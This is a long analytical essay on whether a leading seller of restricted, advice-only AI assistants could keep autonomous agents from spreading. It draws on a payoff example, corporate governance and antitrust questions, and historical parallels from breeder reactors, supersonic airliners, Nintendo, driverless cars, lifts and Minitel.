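| Leader sells only advice | 10, 2 | 4, 9 |
| Leader also sells agents | 14, 1 | 7, 4 |

Each company earns more by selling agents, whatever the other does. Selling agents would raise the leader's profit from $4 billion to $7 billion if the rival also sells them, and from $10 billion to $14 billion if it doesn't. The leader would earn more if neither company sold agents than if both did, but the rival would earn less, $2 billion instead of $4 billion.

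A firm promise from the leader never to sell agents can even create the competitor. Suppose it costs the rival another $5 billion a year to develop agents. If the leader sells agents too, the rival would lose $1 billion a year by entering, so it sticks to advice. If the leader has bound itself not to, the rival would make $4 billion by entering, twice what it earns from advice. A more believable promise makes the rival's investment safer.

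None of this applies while agents are so unreliable that selling them would lose the leader customers. The leader then has a business reason to hold back, even without a promise. Its promise matters only once agents are profitable, when keeping it means giving up that profit.

Anthropic's dispute with OpenClaw users shows how quickly a rival can take advantage of a restriction. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed outside agent tools on its subscriptions again, but with a separate monthly credit. Angry customers said they were switching to Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free use. Anthropic imposed the restriction to ration computing power, however, and did not object to the agents themselves.

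A better example of a leader relaxing is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public but non-binding safety commitments. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous research in cases where it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators even if its competitors don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

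### What a charter can hold in place

In the example, the leader gains $3 billion or $4 billion a year by breaking its promise. It will keep the promise only if breaking it costs more than that, or if someone other than the shareholders decides.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic describes this purpose in its prospectus as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The structure protects directors who turn down a profitable product, but doesn't require them to do so. The purpose doesn't mention autonomy, and Anthropic sells agents. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests properly, and shareholders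 seldom object to high profits.

The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trustees elect and can remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board, and ordinary shareholders have no vote on those seats. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

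Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public-benefit status might cause some investors to discount its stock. Such a discount would be a good sign for anyone relying on the promise, because it would mean those investors expect the company's restraint to cost it money.

A company that wanted to sell only advice could make a more binding commitment. Its charter could explicitly prohibit autonomous agents and give an outside charity the right to sue if the company built them, or its contracts could promise customers large payments if it did. These measures might well keep the leader restricted to advice, but they would also assure its rival that it would have the agent market to itself.

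### Setting norms and making agreements

The leader would escape this problem if its rivals copied its restraint. Anthropic hopes to have this kind of influence. Its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave, says that commercial success lets the company influence policy and industry norms more. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and more safety work. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

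However, publishing a framework or agreeing with an essay costs a company little. More money is at stake in products, and there Anthropic's example has encouraged the development of agents. According to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, shortly before OpenAI released Codex, and Anthropic's agents were the first to attract large numbers of people who don't write code. Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic for playing down in its prospectus both the danger from AI and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Rivals are unlikely to adopt a costly norm if the company promoting it won't tell investors that it is prepared to bear the cost.

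A formal agreement would be more reliable. In the table, if both companies give up agents, the leader gains $3 billion and the rival loses $2 billion, so the leader could pay the rival to join and still gain. But American antitrust law forbids a company from paying a competitor to stay out of a market, and even an agreement without payment is risky.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026. They allege that Amodei's essay and the responses to it were part of an illegal agreement to slow development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, but no court had approved this by 3 October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI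 Slowdown*).

The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement, since American courts generally require more evidence than similar behavior by several companies. In the plaintiffs' view, the law allows a leading company to slow down by itself, which invites competitors, but not to arrange for those competitors to slow down too.

The plaintiffs also accept that the companies may ask the government for an exemption. Amodei had already asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. If Congress granted one, the restraint would depend on legislation, which market dominance was supposed to make unnecessary.

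### Safety work and time

Revenue from assistants can also pay for research that makes AI safer. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 1 per cent of revenue would be about $670 million a year, or 19 times what LawZero had raised by the spring of 2026. The seller of a dominant assistant could spend that much without falling far behind. It could also let safety researchers use the assistant for free, for example to look for faults in other companies' agents.

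A commercial lead can also give a company time for testing. A company that is a year ahead of its least careful competitor can test for part of that year and still release its next model first, but one that is already behind can't delay anyone else by waiting. Anthropic's revised policy follows this reasoning, since it dropped the promise to delay when the company has no significant lead.

How much good this does depends on who would otherwise have had the customers. If a careful company takes them from a careless one, much of the chip spending and most of the investor excitement would have happened anyway, and the safety research is a gain. The case is weaker for a company that creates a new market, as OpenAI did in 2022, because its success brings in money that might otherwise have stayed out of AI.

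The argument also gives a company no particular reason to restrict its product. Anthropic uses the money and influence from selling agents in the same way, and businesses pay it far more for long tasks than for quick answers.

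## Restricted products that won while their rivals withered

A few restricted products took a market while a more ambitious rival faded. Most of the world's nuclear power stations can't make their own fuel, although engineers spent decades on reactors that can. Airliners fly no faster than they did in 1970. In the late 1980s, most American game consoles ran only games Nintendo had approved. These cases support the market-dominance route only if the rivals faded because they lost customers.

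### Reactors that cannot breed their own fuel

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. A light-water reactor, which is cooled by plain water, runs mainly on uranium-235. A breeder reactor uses faster neutrons to turn the other 99.3 per cent into plutonium, and makes more plutonium than it burns. It can get about a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium as a light-water reactor does. The physicist Enrico Fermi predicted in 1945 that the first country to develop a breeder would have a great advantage over the others.

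Plutonium can also be used to make nuclear weapons. Light-water reactors produce some, but it stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste unless somebody separates it. A breeder programme has to separate plutonium routinely to make new fuel. The light-water reactor is therefore more limited than the breeder, and safer with respect to nuclear weapons.

The US Navy developed light-water reactors to drive submarines, and Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) argues that this head start is largely why they dominate, even though experts considered other designs better. To get electricity companies to buy the reactors, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices in the mid-1960s and lost heavily on them. The American government helped by limiting what those companies would have to pay after an accident. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study*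 (2017) gives a very uncertain estimate that, up to 2005, this protection was worth at least as much as all the government's research on civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972.

Cowan's explanation fits the gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors that competed with light-water reactors in the 1960s better than it fits breeders, which were not ready for sale. At first, the success of light-water reactors helped breeders. More light-water reactors would use up cheap uranium sooner, and their spent fuel would supply plutonium to start the first breeders.

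By 1975, light-water reactors had dominated American sales for nearly a decade without starving research on breeders. Electricity companies were ordering almost nothing else by the late 1960s, yet the breeder was by then the largest civilian power programme of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear research. In 1971 President Nixon made a demonstration breeder the top priority of his energy policy. Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010), in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, a history for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, cite official figures of about $1.8 billion for the programme up to 1974 and $481 million for 1975 alone.

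One kind of breeder did lose its funding in those years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had operated a small reactor fuelled with molten salt from 1965 to 1969, and in 1972 it asked for $350 million over 11 years to develop a breeder version. The officials who controlled its funding had already committed to breeders cooled by liquid sodium. They told the laboratory to stop in 1973 and, after a brief revival, again in 1976. A single agency could end the work because it was paying for both designs.

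Sodium-cooled breeders lost their purpose when nuclear power grew far more slowly than planners expected. In 1974 the commission forecast about 2,000 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2008, but the country ended up with about 100. Uranium also turned out to be abundant, and it makes up so little of the cost of nuclear electricity that breeders could save hardly any money. Cochran and colleagues calculate that uranium at $130 a kilogram adds 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. They expect a breeder to cost at least 25 per cent more to build, or about $1,000 more per kilowatt of capacity. If financing costs 10 per cent of that a year and the plant runs 90 per cent of the time, each kilowatt-hour costs an extra

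$100 ÷ (0.9 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.3 cents

Even a breeder that needed no uranium would produce electricity for about a cent more. For it to break even, uranium would have to cost about $550 a kilogram, and more after counting the cost of separating the plutonium. Between 1970 and 2009, uranium mostly cost less than $50 a kilogram, apart from two peaks.

Real breeders did much worse than this calculation suggests, mainly because of the sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. Russia's BN-600 reactor had 27 sodium leaks between 1980 and 1997, 14 of which caused fires. Workers may need months to drain and flush a sodium-cooled reactor before they can repair anything inside it. France's Superphénix, the only breeder of commercial size, cost about $14 billion in 2007 dollars and produced less than 7 per cent of the electricity it could have. Private companies had already tried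 a breeder, Fermi 1, near Detroit. Part of its core melted in 1966, it ran at 3.4 per cent of its capacity in 1971, and its owners then declined to buy more fuel.

Governments began to worry more about plutonium after 1974, when India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium it had separated for its breeder programme. In 1977 President Carter, building on a decision by President Ford, indefinitely deferred commercial plutonium separation in the United States. He also tried to cancel the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee, the planned demonstration breeder, but Congress kept funding it. President Reagan lifted the deferral and revived the project in 1981. But its estimated cost had risen from $699 million in 1972 to $1.7 billion in 1974 and over $4 billion by 1983, and Congress ended the funding that October.

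So the project survived under Carter, who opposed it because of nuclear weapons, but Congress cancelled it under a president who supported it. Carter's delays may have added to the cost, but the estimate had more than doubled before he took office. In *Fast reactor development in the United States*, Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel write that proliferation and poor economics were more important than safety in ending American breeders. The panel's members are arms-control experts, who have their own reasons to dislike plutonium, and Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote its chapter on Russia, did not share the overview's pessimism about breeders. But people with quite different politics also thought breeders were uneconomic. A 1982 study for the conservative Heritage Foundation reported that uranium would have to become nearly 18 times as expensive for breeders to break even.

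Other governments carried on with breeders. Russia has two large ones in operation, which started up in 1980 and 2016, and plans to pour the first concrete for a bigger one by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International. India's 500-megawatt breeder started its first chain reaction in April 2026, more than 15 years late and at over twice the planned cost, according to IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026). China has been faster. Its first 600-megawatt breeder joined the grid in early 2024, and the second probably began trial operation in autumn 2026, about when its builders had planned, according to Zhang (2026).

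These governments want secure energy supplies and don't need to make a profit. India may also want the plutonium. Cochran and colleagues estimate that its new breeder reactor could make enough for 20 to 30 nuclear weapons a year, and India has refused to open its breeders to international inspectors. Cheap electricity from light-water reactors gave India no reason to abandon the option of making plutonium for weapons. Still, breeders are decades behind schedule. In the 1970s, supporters expected thousands of them by about 2010, but by 2010 supporters were predicting commercial use around 2050.

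### Airliners that stay below the speed of sound

Supersonic airliners also had government backing. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, the United States started its own programme a year later, and the Soviet Union developed the Tupolev Tu-144. Boeing meanwhile designed the 747, a wide-body jet that flew below the speed of sound but could carry more than 350 people. Boeing expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance passenger travel within a few years, so it put the 747's cockpit on an upper deck to let airlines later convert the planes into freighters with a nose door.

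Airlines preferred the slower aircraft because it cost much less per passenger. Concorde had about 100 seats and burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747. It saved a traveller about three and a half hours. If a ticket cost $3,500 more, the faster flight would be worthwhile only to someone who valued their time at over $1,000 an hour. There were enough such people to fill a few daily flights between London, Paris and New York, but not enough to support a whole industry.

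Concorde's development cost well over £1 billion, several times the original estimate. Airlines had taken out options on more than 70 aircraft, but only British Airways and Air France, both then state-owned, put any into service, with seven each. Spread over 14 aircraft, £1 billion comes to more than £70 million each, compared with £5 million each if spread over 200. As airlines withdrew, each lost order made the project look worse to those that remained.

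The American programme ended before it produced an aircraft. Boeing had won the contract with a design for a larger and faster airliner than Concorde, and the government was paying most of the cost. In March 1971, after spending close to $1 billion, Congress refused further funding. Opponents objected to the cost and the noise, and some scientists feared damage to the upper atmosphere. Airlines were still interested when Congress stopped the project, and had reserved 122 places in the queue for the aircraft.

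A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ban on civil supersonic flight over American land took effect in April 1973, three months after Pan Am and TWA had given up their options on Concorde. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people below hear as a loud double bang. According to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026), the FAA acted after surveys found public concern about noise. The airlines may have expected the ban, since the FAA had proposed it in 1970.

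The ban closed off routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which made it harder to spread the cost of development over many aircraft. But it can't be the whole explanation, because supersonic flight over the ocean remained legal and for half a century no manufacturer brought out a successor to Concorde. NASA and Boeing worked on one in the 1990s, but NASA ended the programme in 1999 after Boeing decided the aircraft would not be profitable. The Tu-144 didn't need to make a profit, but it was unreliable and carried passengers on only 55 flights. No airline has offered supersonic flights since Concorde retired in 2003.

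The ban protected people on the ground from noise. They had no say in which aircraft the airlines bought, and without a law, neither an airline nor its passengers would have had to take the noise into account. Passenger safety had little to do with the ban. Concorde had one fatal crash, in 2000, after 24 years in service.

Supersonic flight continued after it lost the airliner market. Air forces had other reasons to value speed and kept buying faster aircraft, so engineers kept improving the engines and materials. In January 2025 the XB-1, a small test aircraft from the American company Boom, broke the sound barrier. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) calls it the first independently developed jet to do so. The XB-1 also flew in conditions where the air bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground.

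In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban, and a year later the agency proposed to replace it with a noise limit. The aviation news service AIN (2026) reports that the proposal would limit the shock wave's pressure at the surface to 0.11 pounds per square foot, roughly an eighteenth of what Concorde produced. The FAA planned to propose a second rule later in 2026. Boom still has to show that airlines will buy its planned airliner in large numbers. But a legal limit can disappear within a few years once a company can meet the original objection and a government wants the technology. A developer of autonomous agents would try to get limits on its product removed in the same way.

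### Nintendo's lockout chip

In the early 1980s, anyone could make cartridges for the leading American game console, the Atari 2600. Shops filled with poor games, and customers lost interest. American sales of home video games fell from about $3 billion in 1983 to about $100 million in 1985, when Nintendo began selling its Nintendo Entertainment System in the United States.

Nintendo had put a chip in the console and a matching one in every approved cartridge. If the two didn't exchange the right signals, the console kept restarting, so publishers needed a licence. Under its terms, Nintendo checked the content, manufactured the cartridges itself, and allowed most publishers only five games a year. Publishers also had to keep each game off rival consoles for two years.

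Children wanted Nintendo's console for games such as *Super Mario Bros.*, and few would have cared about the chip. The chip mattered more to shopkeepers, who had been left with piles of unsold cartridges and needed some assurance that this would not happen again. By the end of the decade, Nintendo had 80 to 90 per cent of American console sales.

The licence terms hurt other consoles more directly than lost sales did. A publisher that could make only one version of a game chose the console with the most owners, so Atari and Sega had few of the popular games to offer. This resembles the growing lead in Arthur's model, strengthened by a contract. Nintendo also went to court against Atari Games, a separate company from the console maker, which had obtained the chip's program from the US Copyright Office by falsely claiming to need it for a lawsuit, then used it to make cartridges that worked.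 An appeals court ruled against Atari Games in 1992. Some smaller publishers got past the lock by sending a burst of voltage to the chip.

Nintendo's dominance lasted only a few years. Sega, which also earned money from arcade machines and sales abroad, released a more powerful console in 1989. Nintendo dropped its exclusivity rule around the same time, under pressure from antitrust authorities. In 1993 both companies sold a version of the fighting game *Mortal Kombat*. Nintendo insisted on removing the blood, and Sega's version sold far better. After losing sales to a competitor without this restriction, Nintendo allowed blood in the sequel a year later.

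The personal computer was the truly open alternative, since anyone could write and sell a program for it. In the late 1980s a Nintendo console cost about $100 and a home computer often cost over $1,000, so the console was the easy choice for a family that only wanted to play games. But millions of people and firms bought computers for other work, and their money paid for faster machines whatever happened in the games market. Intel, the main maker of processors for personal computers, spent nearly $1 billion on research in 1993, when *Doom* showed how well its chips could run an action game.

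Nintendo locked its console to prevent another flood of bad games and to collect a fee on every cartridge, not to avert a catastrophe. It imposed the restriction itself, whereas the limits on breeder reactors and supersonic aircraft came mostly from engineering, governments and cost. The case suggests that a company can keep a product locked while the lock is profitable.

### When a restricted product starves its rival

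Breeder reactors and supersonic airliners, the two rivals that withered, cost more than the restricted products for the same service, needed enormous investments that couldn't be made in small steps, and faced legal limits. The personal computer shared only the higher price, and it survived. Three cases are too few to establish how much each condition mattered, particularly since both rivals that withered met all of them.

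| | Breeder reactors | Supersonic airliners | Personal computers for games | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cost for the same service | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the buyer also needed a computer for other work | Usually not, compared with advice |
| Huge, indivisible investment | Yes | Yes | No | For training leading models, but not for turning them into agents |
| Legal limits | On plutonium separation in the United States, 1977–1981 | Over American land since 1973 | Hardly any | Few so far |

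Of the conditions for starving a product, agents meet the first least well. The supersonic passenger in the example pays $1,000 for each hour she saves. The accountant who delegates her bookkeeping pays $10 more for computing and saves an hour and a half, which works out to less than $7 per hour saved. Even if the agent's mistakes cost her another $40 on average, she pays only about $33 per hour. Breeder reactors and Concorde also became more expensive as their builders learned more about them, while each new generation of AI chips makes a given amount of computing cheaper.

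Full autonomy could be different, because a customer who already has a supervised agent saves only a few more minutes per task by giving up oversight, and the extra mistakes could easily cost her more than that time is worth. Where they do, an autonomous agent is like Concorde, an expensive way to save a little more time. Supervised agents might then keep customers away from autonomous ones, as the 747 did with supersonic aircraft, but only as long as autonomous agents make more expensive mistakes.

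The second condition is partly met. A half-built breeder reactor produces no electricity, and Congress could end the American supersonic airliner with a single decision. Training a leading AI model also takes a great deal of money at once, but several companies can afford it, and the model earns money as an assistant before anyone turns it into an agent. A seller can add autonomy in small steps and charge for each one. The American breeder budget for 1975 was about $1.6 billion in 2006 dollars. Adjusted for inflation since 2006, that is about two weeks of Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026.

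Law has been a weak obstacle to agents so far. The European Union has postponed its human oversight requirement for high-risk systems, and an American court has let Perplexity's shopping assistant back into Amazon. Sonic booms disturbed voters at once, and India's nuclear test gave governments a specific event to react to, but the worst dangers of autonomous agents are still predictions. A serious accident could quickly lead to restrictions, though these would come from law rather than the popularity of assistants.

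Money from outside the market mattered in every case. Breeder reactors kept their budgets for years without customers because governments believed they would need them. Britain and France finished Concorde after nearly every foreign airline had backed out, and office workers paid for the computers that later ran *Doom*. Agent developers can likewise draw on investors, advertising profits and governments. Unlike breeder reactors and airliners, agents also already do some of the research for the next generation of their kind.

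## Restricted products that did not stop freer ones

Some restricted products sold just as well as light-water reactors or subsonic airliners, but the freer technology survived alongside them and sometimes replaced them. Most of the freer technologies had funding that didn't depend on winning the restricted product's customers, and sometimes that funding came from the company selling the restricted product.

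### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Cars are the closest parallel to AI assistants and agents. A lane-departure warning alerts the driver, who does the steering. A hands-free system steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. A robotaxi drives with nobody at the wheel. It acts more freely than the other two systems, but its aim is still as narrow as the auction bot's, since it goes where the passenger asks and then stops.

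The Israeli company Mobileye is the leading seller of driver assistance. According to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, Mobileye's chips are in more than 230 million vehicles, and it shipped 35.7 million systems that year, up from 29.0 million in 2024. Carmakers build roughly 90 million cars and light trucks a year, so Mobileye supplied systems for about 40 per cent of them. Industry estimates have put its share of the narrower market for camera-based driver assistance as high as about 70 per cent.

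Nearly all of Mobileye's $1.9 billion in revenue came from driver-assistance systems, an average of about $53 per system. Most of these systems do simple jobs such as warning of a collision or braking in an emergency. Mobileye launched a hands-free system, SuperVision, in 2021 and had delivered only a little over 350,000 of them by the end of 2025.

Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, began as a Google project in 2009. It hired engineers from teams that had competed in driverless races run by the American military's research agency. According to court documents, Google spent about $1.1 billion on the project up to 2015, before it had carried a paying passenger. Google's parent company, Alphabet, promised Waymo another $5 billion in 2024 and was still the majority investor when Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026.

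Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That month it also opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

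At an assumed $20 a ride, the California rides would bring in about $370 million a year, a fifth of Mobileye's revenue. Waymo also drives nearly half its miles in the state without a passenger. A company with only fares to fund it might have given up long ago, but Waymo could draw on Alphabet's advertising profits.

Companies without such a parent were more likely to give up, and this is the best evidence that driver assistance can draw funding away from driverless cars. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, their driverless-car venture. Ford said profitable driverless cars were a long way off and it would concentrate on driver assistance. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise, after spending more than $10 billion, and combined the team with the one working on its hands-free system, Super Cruise. In both cases a car maker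 moved money to a restricted product it could sell sooner, as one would expect on the market-dominance route.

Driver assistance was not the only reason Cruise and Argo closed. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permit. Both companies were also Waymo's competitors, so their closure left engineers it could hire and customers it could serve. The number of driverless programmes fell, but Waymo, the best of them, kept its funding.

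Driverless cars arrived later than their developers had promised, but driver assistance probably explains little of the delay. Waymo had a rich parent company and no driver assistance business to divert its funding, yet it took from 2009 to 2020 to open a driverless service to the public. That suggests the problem was hard, and car makers that kept their programmes going would have faced it with less experience.

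Google itself had considered selling a driver-assistance system for highways, and in 2013 it tested one on employees who had promised to watch the road. Cameras in the cars showed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. Google dropped the product and worked only on cars that needed no driver, a decision that would have been much harder for a company that needed the sales. It thought that restricting the system to assisting a driver made it more dangerous, because people stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always drives well.

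Mobileye has used its sales of driver-assistance systems to pay for autonomy. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said when announcing the 2025 results that the company's "cash-generative business" let it keep investing in advanced products, including self-driving systems for robotaxis (Mobileye, 2026). The amounts are modest by Alphabet's standards. Mobileye made a net loss of $392 million in 2025, or a profit of $286 million excluding items such as share-based pay and the falling book value of past acquisitions.

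In 2025 more than 8 million of its customers' cars also sent Mobileye data from 34.5 billion miles of driving. The cars upload small packets describing the road, which Mobileye uses to build maps accurate to a few centimetres for both its assistance and its driverless systems. A car can't learn from a map how to deal with a child running into the road, so this data is much less useful than recordings of the same driving. But mapping that many roads with a fleet of test cars would be very expensive.

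The hardware overlaps even more. SuperVision has a circuit board with two Mobileye chips and requires the driver to watch the road. Chauffeur, a planned system that lets the driver look away, uses the same type of board and adds a second board with a third chip. It also adds radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Mobileye tells car makers that adopting SuperVision is a "significant step" towards autonomous cars. SuperVision in turn came out of Mobileye's research on autonomous driving.

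Mobileye could refuse to help Tesla make its cars more autonomous, but it couldn't stop Tesla from doing so. Tesla's first Autopilot system, which steered on highways from 2015, used a Mobileye chip. The companies fell out in 2016 after a driver died while using Autopilot, and Mobileye accused Tesla of pushing the technology too far. Tesla replaced the chip with its own system and trained its software on video from customers' cars. It charged customers thousands of dollars for a package called Full Self-Driving, years before the cars could drive without supervision. In June 2025 it began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas.

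Driver assistance delayed autonomy at some car makers and funded it at Mobileye and Tesla. It neither delayed nor funded autonomy at Waymo, which developed its own lidar and collected its own data, although mass production of cameras and radars for ordinary cars probably made Waymo's cheaper. About 13 years passed between Mobileye's first chips in production cars, in 2007, and Waymo's driverless service for the public. Driver assistance still has nearly all the sales to private drivers, but it probably caused little delay at the companies closest to full autonomy.

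### Lifts with and without attendants

Lifts that needed no attendant existed for about 60 years before they replaced attended lifts in busy buildings. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the historian Lee Gray, traces push-button lifts from 1886. Over the next two decades, manufacturers installed them in private houses and small apartment buildings. But in large American buildings, attendants operated nearly every lift until about 1950.

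People often attribute this to public fear and a strike. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, said on the radio that the public hated the driverless lift when it appeared in 1900. In his account, after New York lift operators went on strike in 1945, building owners demanded a change, and manufacturers won over passengers with reassuring advertisements, recorded voices and a red stop button. Henn presented this as a lesson for the designers of driverless cars.

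The strike did happen, and the labour historian Joshua Freeman describes it in *Working Class New York*. On 24 September 1945 about 15,000 lift operators, doormen, porters and other building workers walked out. More than a million and a half people stayed at home or milled about in the streets, because few could or would climb dozens of flights of stairs. After five days the governor pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, who gave the strikers favourable terms. Henn says the strike cost New York $100 million in taxes, but Freeman gives that figure as the estimated loss to the whole economy.

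It is much less clear that the strike brought in automatic lifts. Freeman presents the strike as a sign of how powerful New York's unions were. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the strike, emphasises that employers and their allies responded politically by securing the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted sympathy strikes and other union tactics. New York still had 35,000 lift operators in 1950, five years after the strike. By 1963 it had 10,000, according to a union president quoted in a news story that Realtime1960s (1963) reposted. The strike may have given owners one more reason to buy automatic lifts, but the big fall in operator numbers came after manufacturers had made lifts that could handle crowds.

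Early push-button lifts worked well enough in houses but could not handle the morning rush in a tall office building. Passengers had to open and close both the lift's door and the shaft's door by hand, and the lift answered only one call at a time. In 1925, engineers at Otis, the largest manufacturer, solved part of the problem with "collective control", which let the lift store everyone's calls and pick up passengers going the same way. According to Elevator World, one version had a floor that sensed whether anyone was inside.

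Otis sold collective control for lifts in versions with and without an attendant. Gray explains that passengers still had to close the doors by hand in the version without an attendant, and that owners seldom put it in busy buildings. It was attractive elsewhere because it saved wages. In 1927 an Otis employee calculated that an apartment house running two lifts day and night needed four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year.

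As late as 1950, Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, thought lifts without operators were "not practical" in busy offices. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes his patented alternative, in which an operator on the ground floor would watch several lifts by television, ask the passengers where they were going and press the buttons for them. This would have kept a person in charge while freeing the operator's space in the lift.

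Better electronics soon made Shirley's idea unnecessary. Time's *Goods & Services* reported on a new Otis system in an insurance company's building in Evanston, Illinois, which sent more lifts up in the morning and more down at closing time. Otis said it made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time and cost only 2.5 per cent more to install than lifts with operators. For a $40,000 lift, that would be an extra $1,000, or a year's pay for one operator in the 1927 calculation.

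Some passengers' fear slowed the switch to automatic lifts a little, keeping some operators in their jobs for perhaps a few years even though the machines already worked. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 New Yorker article predicting that owners would keep operators in their new automatic lifts until tenants were "brave enough" to press the buttons themselves. Westinghouse and Otis introduced recorded voices to help passengers get used to the machines. By 1963 some young women in New York would not enter an empty lift, but they seem to have been afraid of other passengers rather than the controls.

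Small buildings kept the automatic lift on the market, because an attendant's wages were hard to justify for a dozen families. Owners of busy buildings also funded automation by paying for improvements to their attended lifts that would make operators more productive. Otis's improvements gradually took over the operator's tasks, first slowing the lift smoothly, then stopping it level with the floor, then deciding where to stop. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, notes that lift operator was apparently the only one of 270 occupations in the 1950 American census that automation eliminated.

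### Minitel, AOL and the open web

In 1982 the French telephone administration began giving households Minitel, a free terminal with a small screen and a keyboard that could replace the printed phone book. People also used it to book trains, check their bank balances and chat with strangers. Other companies supplied most of the services, but they needed approval, and the telephone administration collected the money through the phone bill. Users couldn't run their own programs on the basic terminal. At its peak in the 1990s, Minitel had about 9 million terminals and 25 million users in a country of about 60 million people.

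Minitel may have delayed the internet in France. In 1997 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that it could hold back new uses of information technology. About 14 per cent of people in France used the internet in 2000, about two years after Britain reached that level. The price of computers or the shortage of websites in French could explain some of the delay. By 2010 more than three quarters of people in France were online, and Minitel closed in 2012.

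The delay hardly affected the technology, because French customers weren't funding its development. A restricted product can win a whole country without reducing funding for researchers in another. American government agencies had funded the internet since the 1960s, and Tim Berners-Lee invented the web in 1989 while working at CERN, a physics laboratory in Geneva. In 1993 CERN let anyone use the web's software for free.

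America Online (AOL) was the American equivalent. Subscribers dialled in to a collection of news, games, shops and chat rooms that AOL chose. By 1997 about half of American homes with internet access had it through AOL, and subscriptions in the United States peaked at nearly 27 million in 2002. AOL had given up its main restriction long before that peak, adding a web browser in the mid-1990s because its customers wanted the web. It became the easiest way for millions of people to reach the web, even as the web was replacing it.

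AOL even helped pay for open software. In 1998 it agreed to buy Netscape, which made a web browser. For several years it employed many of the programmers working on Mozilla, a browser whose code anyone could use and change. AOL dismissed most of them in 2003 but pledged $2 million to a new foundation, which continued the work and released Firefox in 2004.

In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain explained why the open systems won. He called a system "generative" if outsiders can use it to build things its makers never thought of. A word-processing machine did one job well, but a personal computer could run a spreadsheet or a game as soon as somebody wrote one. Likewise, AOL's staff had to choose what to add to their service, while anybody could put up a website. A closed product may be better at launch and still fall behind because fewer people improve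 it.

But open machines also run viruses, and Zittrain feared that people would tire of this and switch to "tethered appliances", which the maker still controls after selling them. One of his main examples was the first iPhone, from 2007, which ran only the programs Apple had put on it.

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, a few months after the book came out. Anyone could now write a program for the iPhone, but Apple reviewed each one before customers could install it, and could remove it later. The store began with about 500 apps and now has around 2 million. Apple got most of the benefit of other people's inventions while keeping its veto. The App Store is a counterexample to the idea that a closed product must stagnate, although customers accepted Apple's control, much as Zittrain had feared.

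The App Store has kept its main restriction for 18 years, during which iPhones came to make up more than half of American smartphones. The seller of a restricted AI assistant could copy this approach by letting other companies add tools after the seller has checked them, which would give customers less reason to leave for an agent. But a tool that makes payments or sends messages lets the assistant act, so the seller would have to either reject the tools customers wanted most or sell something close to an agent.

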